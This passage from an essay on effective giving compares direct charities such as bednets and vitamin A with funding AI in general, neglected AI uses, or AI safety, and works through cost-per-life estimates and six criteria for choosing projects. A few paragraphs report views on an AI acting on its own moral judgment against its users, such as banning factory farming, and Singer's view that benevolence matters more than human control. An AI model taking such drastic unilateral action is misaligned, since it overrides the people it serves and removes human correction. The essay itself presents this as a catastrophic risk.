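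The doubts about the technology have become less convincing as AI has improved, but better models aren't evidence about which policies reduce suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests taking AI seriously without letting it displace all other work. Its priorities include building a community of people who work on AI with suffering in mind, and research on neglected topics such as artificial suffering and the worst ways AI could fail. Vinding, who also wants to reduce suffering, had already replied to Gloor point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

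Gloor's argument shows why many people might want to influence the same AI, but they may want different things from it. The Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* (2024), an opinion piece, imagines an AI that takes animals seriously enough to ban experiments on them. An animal advocate might welcome the ban, while a donor funding research on ageing could no longer support experiments on mice. The piece quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who cares more about whether a superintelligence is benevolent than about whether humans control it. He thinks the outcome could still be good if animals' interests sometimes outweighed ours.

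### Would an AI that does what people want help neglected causes?

Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists eight kinds of problem that could remain even if developers succeed in making AI do what people want. They include the treatment of animals, the welfare of AI systems, and serious moral mistakes. He thinks failing at even one could be catastrophic. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of going well, the chance of all eight going well would be about 6 per cent.

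One reader of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* thought that most of these problems were perfectly solvable, often through better governance. Another argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve them itself. Dickens replied that people use "alignment" to mean either that an AI works out what is right and does it, or that it does what people ask. He believes that almost all current research aims at obedience, which wouldn't solve the problems on his list. For example, he notes that nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

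A possible middle course is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. *Which is better for sentient beings* argues that such an AI would almost certainly care about every being that can feel, because this concern follows naturally from values people already have. By contrast, nobody could correct an AI with fixed ethical views if those views turned out to be wrong. Adrià Moret would rather not rely on human reflection to include animals and digital minds, so his "sentientist" version of the proposal takes account of them from the start.

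Current methods are less ambitious. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), Dickens compares them to giving an AI a list of virtues. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models include animal welfare as one value among many, and he guesses that an AI trained this way wouldn't ban factory farming against its users' wishes. He isn't sure it should, because an AI that takes drastic action based on its own moral views could cause a catastrophe if those views were slightly wrong.

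Dickens tries to put numbers on all this. He gives a 30 per cent chance to futures with enough time to solve alignment properly, because AI develops slowly or people agree to stop. He gives a 15 per cent chance to futures in which something like today's methods turns out to work. In the first group he thinks aligned AI has an 80 per cent chance of being good for animals, and in the second 50 per cent. The overall chance, if AI is aligned in one of these ways, is

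(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / (30% + 15%) = 70%

He uses 50 per cent to mean that he has no idea, and the result depends on which kind of success is more likely. If the 30 and the 15 were swapped, the result would fall to 60 per cent. A researcher on wild animals put the chance at only about 30 per cent, expecting developers to lock in today's human values. During the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), participants voted on the statement that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. The votes leaned towards disagreement but were widely spread.

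Whether an obedient AI would help a neglected cause seems to depend on why people neglect it. Many people would like to end extreme poverty but won't pay much to do it. If AI made it cheap enough, they might do it. The same could be true of factory farming, where Dickens expects that an AI would invent cheap synthetic meat. Wild animals are a harder case, because many people want to preserve nature as it is, including the suffering in it.

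People can also neglect a problem because they don't understand it. In *Ant-aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to doing what ants want, in terms ants would recognise. They never study infectious disease, so they are helpless when an epidemic strikes. An AI that only carried out requests might similarly leave people with problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

Jacy Reese Anthis (2018) concludes in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk Through Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that advocates should work directly on human values by widening the range of beings people care about. He expects factory farming to disappear eventually because it is inefficient. He worries more about minds that nobody finds appealing, such as software that runs a mine and might be able to suffer. Humans have a selfish reason to make AI obey them but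 none to protect these minds, so he expects work on protecting them to stay neglected.

A common reply is to make AI safe first and improve values later. Anthis answers that developers may lock in an AI's values early, and that trusting later generations to choose well assumes they will have good values, which is the point in dispute. He concedes that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and considers this the best argument against his position.

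### How other causes can improve AI

Work on another cause can also change how AI turns out. Research on what animals feel would help developers who wanted an AI to treat animals well. Another example, from research on the strong claim, is pandemic preparedness. Governments that have learned to share data about outbreaks and respond together would have contacts and procedures they could use in an emergency caused by AI. More speculatively, progress on climate change might ease tensions between countries that need to agree on limits to AI.

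Such work may also do lasting good without affecting AI. One commenter compares it with the campaigns for democracy and against slavery, which shaped life after the Industrial Revolution but did little to change how industry developed. If laws and institutions survive the arrival of powerful AI, some of today's reforms could last too.

The conclusion that work on pandemics or climate change also helps with AI is convenient for people who already do that work. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that the help is plausible, not that these are the best ways to improve AI. A donor can count the help as a bonus when comparing projects that are already good for other reasons. But solar panels are a very indirect way to build trust between the United States and China, so someone who mainly wants an agreement on AI would probably do better to fund talks about AI.

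## Criteria for choosing between the direct and the indirect route

A donor considering a particular AI project can test it with six questions. The early ones are the easiest to answer, and if the answer to any of them is bad enough, the donor doesn't need to estimate the rest.

1. What is holding the cause back? Imagine that everyone working on the problem got unlimited expert advice tomorrow, free of charge, and list what they would still lack. If the answer is mostly money, staff, goods or votes, AI has little to offer and the donor should take the direct route.

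2. How much sooner would the AI application arrive because of this money? The donor can find whoever would otherwise build it and ask when they expect to finish. If a company plans to release the same tool next year, a grant that takes a year to produce anything gains no time.

3. How much of the gain gets through? Follow one result, such as a promising drug, through every stage between the AI and the patient, and ask people at each stage whether work is already piling up there. A queue that the donor can't shorten rules the project out. A slow stage without a queue only delays the benefit.

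4. What dangers come with it? Ask somebody with no stake in the project what the most harmful person who could get hold of the tool would do with it. The donor should stop if the project would supply the main thing such a person lacks. If the aim is protection, the donor should also stop if the danger would come forward by as much as the protection.

5. What is lost in the meantime? Find the best direct project the same money could buy, and estimate what it would achieve before the AI application is ready. The indirect route fails if the application could never make up for that.

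6. Does the gain last? Suppose a much better general model comes out a year after the project ends. If it could do the same job without the project's results, and few people would have benefited by then, the money has bought almost nothing.

The question about danger comes before the comparison with direct work because someone who has just calculated that a project could save thousands of lives may be too ready to excuse its risks.

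For a grant that steers AI, the second and third questions give way to how much it lowers the chance of disaster.

### The causes side by side

The table applies the questions to the causes discussed so far. The entries are judgements, and a single project can easily be an exception.

| Cause | Main obstacle | How much of AI's help gets through | Danger or cost that comes with AI | Where a donor might start |
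|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Too few good tests and people to check results | A lot where a good test exists, unknown elsewhere | Research on capability speeds up too | Tests for neglected faults |
| Cyber security | Time to fix flaws and install updates | A lot for companies that control their code, little for volunteers | Attackers get the same ability | Maintainers and engineers |
| Pandemics | Money and rules for masks and clean air | Little unless a health agency can act on an alarm | Help with designing pathogens | Masks and air filters |
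| Ageing and disease | Missing data, then slow trials | Some, until trials fill up | Weapons that need the same biology | Open data and trial capacity |
| Factory farming | Factories, laws and tastes | Little for cultivated meat, perhaps more for plant-based food | More profitable farms | Campaigns and open food data |
| Global poverty | Money, goods and staff | Almost none for bednets, more for weather forecasts | Bad advice to people who are struggling | Nets, or information that people lack |
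| Climate change | Permits, grid connections and loans | Depends on who adopts the software | Emissions from data centres | Cuts available now, and grid software |

The last column doesn't include speeding up AI in general. Ageing and disease come closest to justifying it, because they kill so many people that speeding AI up by even a few minutes could matter, and it is possible to calculate how much.

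### $10 million for AI in general

Suppose a donor has $10 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. The case for giving it to AI in general rests here on four assumptions:

- AI progress is proportional to spending, so an extra 1 per cent of a year's spending buys an extra 1 per cent of a year's progress.
- The capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta stands for all spending on AI.
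- AI will end all deaths as soon as it reaches a certain level.
- Reaching that level sooner adds no danger.

The last two very strongly favor AI. The second also favors it, because leaving out other companies and most salaries makes the gift look larger, although Amazon spends some of its money on things other than AI.

The company spending plans listed in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. The analyst Charles Fitzgerald puts the total at $720 to $740 billion in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). At the higher figure, $10 million is 0.0014 per cent of the year's spending and would fund about 7 minutes of progress. With 62 million deaths a year, ending death 7 minutes sooner would save about 840 people, at $11,900 each. The cost per person is $740 billion divided by 62 million, so a larger gift wouldn't change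 it.

For the direct route, GiveWell (2021), an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates the average cost of saving a life. Its estimates, last updated in November 2025, were $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents to have infants vaccinated, and $5,500 with bednets. The totals for 2025 are similar: GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million that year and expects it to save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000.

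At these prices, $10 million spent on the direct route saves between 1,800 and 2,900 people. That is two to three times as many as the same money would save through AI in general, even though the assumptions favour AI. If AI prevented only a third of deaths, each life it saved would cost about $36,000.

It seems fair to count a life saved from malaria equally with a life that AI saves from ageing, even though people saved from ageing could live for centuries. A child who survives malaria this year will probably still be alive when such AI arrives, if that happens within a few decades, and so could live for centuries too.

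The ranking could reverse if each dollar of this gift did more for AI than the average dollar does. It would have to do 2.2 times as much to match bednets and 3.4 times to match vitamin A. Extra money for general AI more likely does less than average. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft has just cut its plans for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. A company that can't spend the money it has won't progress much faster with another $10 million.

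Averages can mislead on the direct route as well. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that could spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and then $2 million where it is less common, saving 250 at $8,000 each. A donor who gives after the first million is funded pays the higher price. At that price, $10 million would save 1,250 people, still more than 840. But GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to find large differences, so a factor of two is not a safe margin.

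The assumption that speed adds no danger matters most. Bringing AI forward by a year means losing a year of safety work. With Statistics Times' *World population* projecting 8.30 billion people in mid-2026, the gain from speed disappears if that year of work would have cut the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75 per cent of 8.30 billion is 62 million. In other words, the limit is simply the share of people who die in a year. (Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* puts it at 0.76 per cent for 2024.)

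In Beckstead's illustration, a year of safety research is worth 0.125 points, which is well below the limit, so speeding up still does more good than harm. One case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, so the first year of waiting removes 5 points. The gift would then save about 420 people in expectation and kill about 5,600. At that rate of safety progress, speeding up does more harm than good whenever the starting risk is above about 7 per cent. These figures count only people alive today, and counting future generations would lower the limit.

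### $10 million for one neglected use

The donor could instead spend the money on the collection of measurements from ageing tissue. This calculation has its own assumptions:

- The gift brings a useful AI model forward by 3 months.
- Pass-through is 0.3.
- The model leads to a treatment that prevents 100,000 deaths a year.
- AI in general doesn't speed up.

The 3-month speed-up is within the range that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider possible for uses that companies neglect, but they don't estimate its cost. The figure of 100,000 deaths is made up for the example.

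Patients would get the treatment 27 days sooner, which would save about 7,400 people at $1,350 each. To save as many directly, the donor would need to spend about $26 million on vitamin A or $41 million on bednets.

A grant to a laboratory working on the same treatment would have to bring it forward by 27 days. If progress in the laboratory's field is also proportional to spending, a $10 million grant can do that only where the field spends about $135 million a year or less. In a field that spends $10 billion a year, the upper estimate for longevity research in the debate described earlier, the grant would have to be about $740 million.

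The comparison with the laboratory is unfair, though, because it sets a carefully chosen AI project against average research. A donor who searched the direct route just as carefully might find a neglected experiment that achieves far more per dollar than the field's average.

The 3 months are also far from certain, so the donor should multiply them by the chance of getting them. Some funders already value reforms this way. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reproduces a calculation by Dylan Matthews of the funder Coefficient Giving about the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. Matthews calculates that the funder's standards would justify spending $1.7 million on a 1 per cent chance of repealing the law ten years early, an expected speed-up of about five weeks. If the tissue project has a one in four chance of gaining its 3 months, it saves about 1,850 people in expectation,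 barely more than bednets would.

Delay also lowers the estimate. If the treatment is ten years away and the donor applies an obsolescence discount of 10 per cent a year, the original estimate of 7,400 lives falls to about 2,600. The project is then still better than bednets but worse than vitamin A.

The data might also speed up AI in general. On Beckstead's figure, bringing AI forward by a year causes an expected loss of about 10 million lives. Leaving aside any good that faster AI does, the project's benefit would therefore disappear if it sped up general AI by about six hours. That seems unlikely, because six hours is over 50 times the speedup from giving the $10 million to general AI directly. But if a year of safety work is worth 5 points, a speedup of about nine minutes would cancel the benefit. A donor who accepts the 5-point figure should avoid projects with any obvious use to the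 large AI companies.

### $10 million for steering AI

To do as well as bednets, a grant for safety research has to lower the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 4.6 million.

That seems a low bar. If the world spends $1 billion a year on safety research, a year of that research lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points (as in Beckstead's illustration), and this grant is as useful as the average, then the $10 million would lower the risk by 1 in 80,000. That is worth about 100,000 lives, more than 50 times as many as the same money would save through bednets.

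This is the largest and least reliable number in the example. Nobody can check afterwards whether a grant changed a risk by 1 in 80,000, and the result depends heavily on Beckstead's rough figure for a year of safety research. The grant might also replace a company's own spending, or even speed up AI. Given these figures, a donor can reasonably prefer steering, but that preference comes mostly from a belief about how well safety research works.

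The next table shows what would reverse each ranking if everything else stayed the same, using $5,500 as the cost of saving a life with bednets.

| Ranking | What would reverse it |
|---|---|
| Bednets beat AI in general | The gift speeds up AI more than 2.2 times as much as an average dollar does |
| AI in general beats doing nothing | A year of safety work lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 points |
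| The neglected use beats bednets | Its chance of success is below 25 per cent, or pass-through is below 0.07, or the treatment prevents fewer than 25,000 deaths a year |
| The neglected use beats a laboratory | The laboratory's field spends less than $135 million a year |
| Steering beats bednets | The grant lowers the risk of everyone dying by less than 1 in 4.6 million |

### Donors, governments and AI companies

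A small donor has to take most obstacles as given. If hospitals can't run more trials, that counts heavily against paying for faster drug discovery. A government can fund the hospitals, change the approval rules and promise to buy the drug, so an obstacle that rules out a project for a donor may just be the first thing for a government to fix. Governments can also restrict a dangerous use of AI while they support a good one, so they can produce an order effect in a way no private donor can.

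An AI company can help a cause most by providing computing power. Even Meta, which plans to spend the least of the four companies, expects to spend $10 million on capital investment about every 36 minutes this year. A company also has a better idea than outsiders do of what its next model will do, so it can tell whether a tool is about to become unnecessary. Its weakness is commercial pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, which probably makes it harder to set computing power aside for unprofitable uses. Outside donors may be most needed for those uses.

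### Crowded causes and scarce skills

The best choice also depends on what other funders support. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to projects that GiveWell recommends, bringing their total for 2026–2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that each additional dollar does less good, but still expects GiveWell to find more good projects than it can pay for. GiveWell can lower its standard when it has more money. As of May 2026, that standard required a programme to do at least six times as much good per dollar as a benchmark based on giving cash to people in extreme poverty.

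The effect of a gift can also depend on what other funders would have paid for without it. If GiveWell would have funded a vitamin A programme anyway, a donor who gives the programme $50 frees $50 of GiveWell's money for something else, perhaps bednets.

Leaving the direct route just because a large funder has arrived would be a mistake. The same funder says in another announcement that it is urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity, so the indirect route is getting more crowded too. Reid also argues for funding direct work soon, because saving a life costs less now than it will once more funders support similar programmes.

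When money is plentiful, people who can use it well become more valuable. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving asks whether there will be enough concrete plans, and enough leaders to carry them out, for the billions that may soon be available. Someone who could run a vaccination programme might do more good by running one than by earning money to give to AI research. A biologist with access to rare tissue samples could do more for the indirect route than most programmers.

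People can sometimes take both routes. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest preparing current work for automation by looking for tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are nearly within AI's reach. They also recommend using standard templates and keeping examples of good work that an AI could learn from. The manager of a bednet programme, for example, could do this with delivery plans without taking much away from the programme.

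### Risk aversion and splitting the money

Bednets almost certainly save some lives, whereas the tissue project may well achieve nothing. At a one in four chance of success, the project saves about as many people on average as bednets do, so a donor who dislikes the risk of wasting the money will choose bednets.

That is a reasonable preference about one's own giving, but it is harder to defend as concern for the people affected. Sixty-two million people die each year, and a few thousand more or fewer deaths hardly change how well off the world is. The usual reason for caution, that a further gain matters less to someone who already has plenty, has little relevance at that scale. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes for humanity has more reason to be interested in steering AI, even if any one grant will probably make no difference.

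Splitting the money between the routes often does less good than funding the better one. If each dollar spent on bednets saves the same number of people, moving half the budget to a worse project lowers the expected number of people saved. A half-funded dataset may also be too small to train a model. Splitting makes more sense for a funder large enough to exhaust the best opportunities on one route, or for a donor who can't decide how much future generations count and wants to give each view some weight.

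A small test can be a better hedge. Suppose the tissue project has only a 20 per cent chance of success. It would save about 1,500 people in expectation, so the donor should buy bednets and save about 1,800. But suppose the first $1 million of the project would show whether the rest will work. If it will, the donor spends the other $9 million on finishing the project and saves 7,400 people. If it won't, the donor spends the $9 million on bednets and saves about 1,640. The expected total is about 2,800, more than from committing all the money to either option at the start. Real pilots are less conclusive, and some take so long that the AI has advanced before they finish. Even so, the donor could pay for measurements from a few hundred people and check whether they improve an existing model before paying for the full collection.
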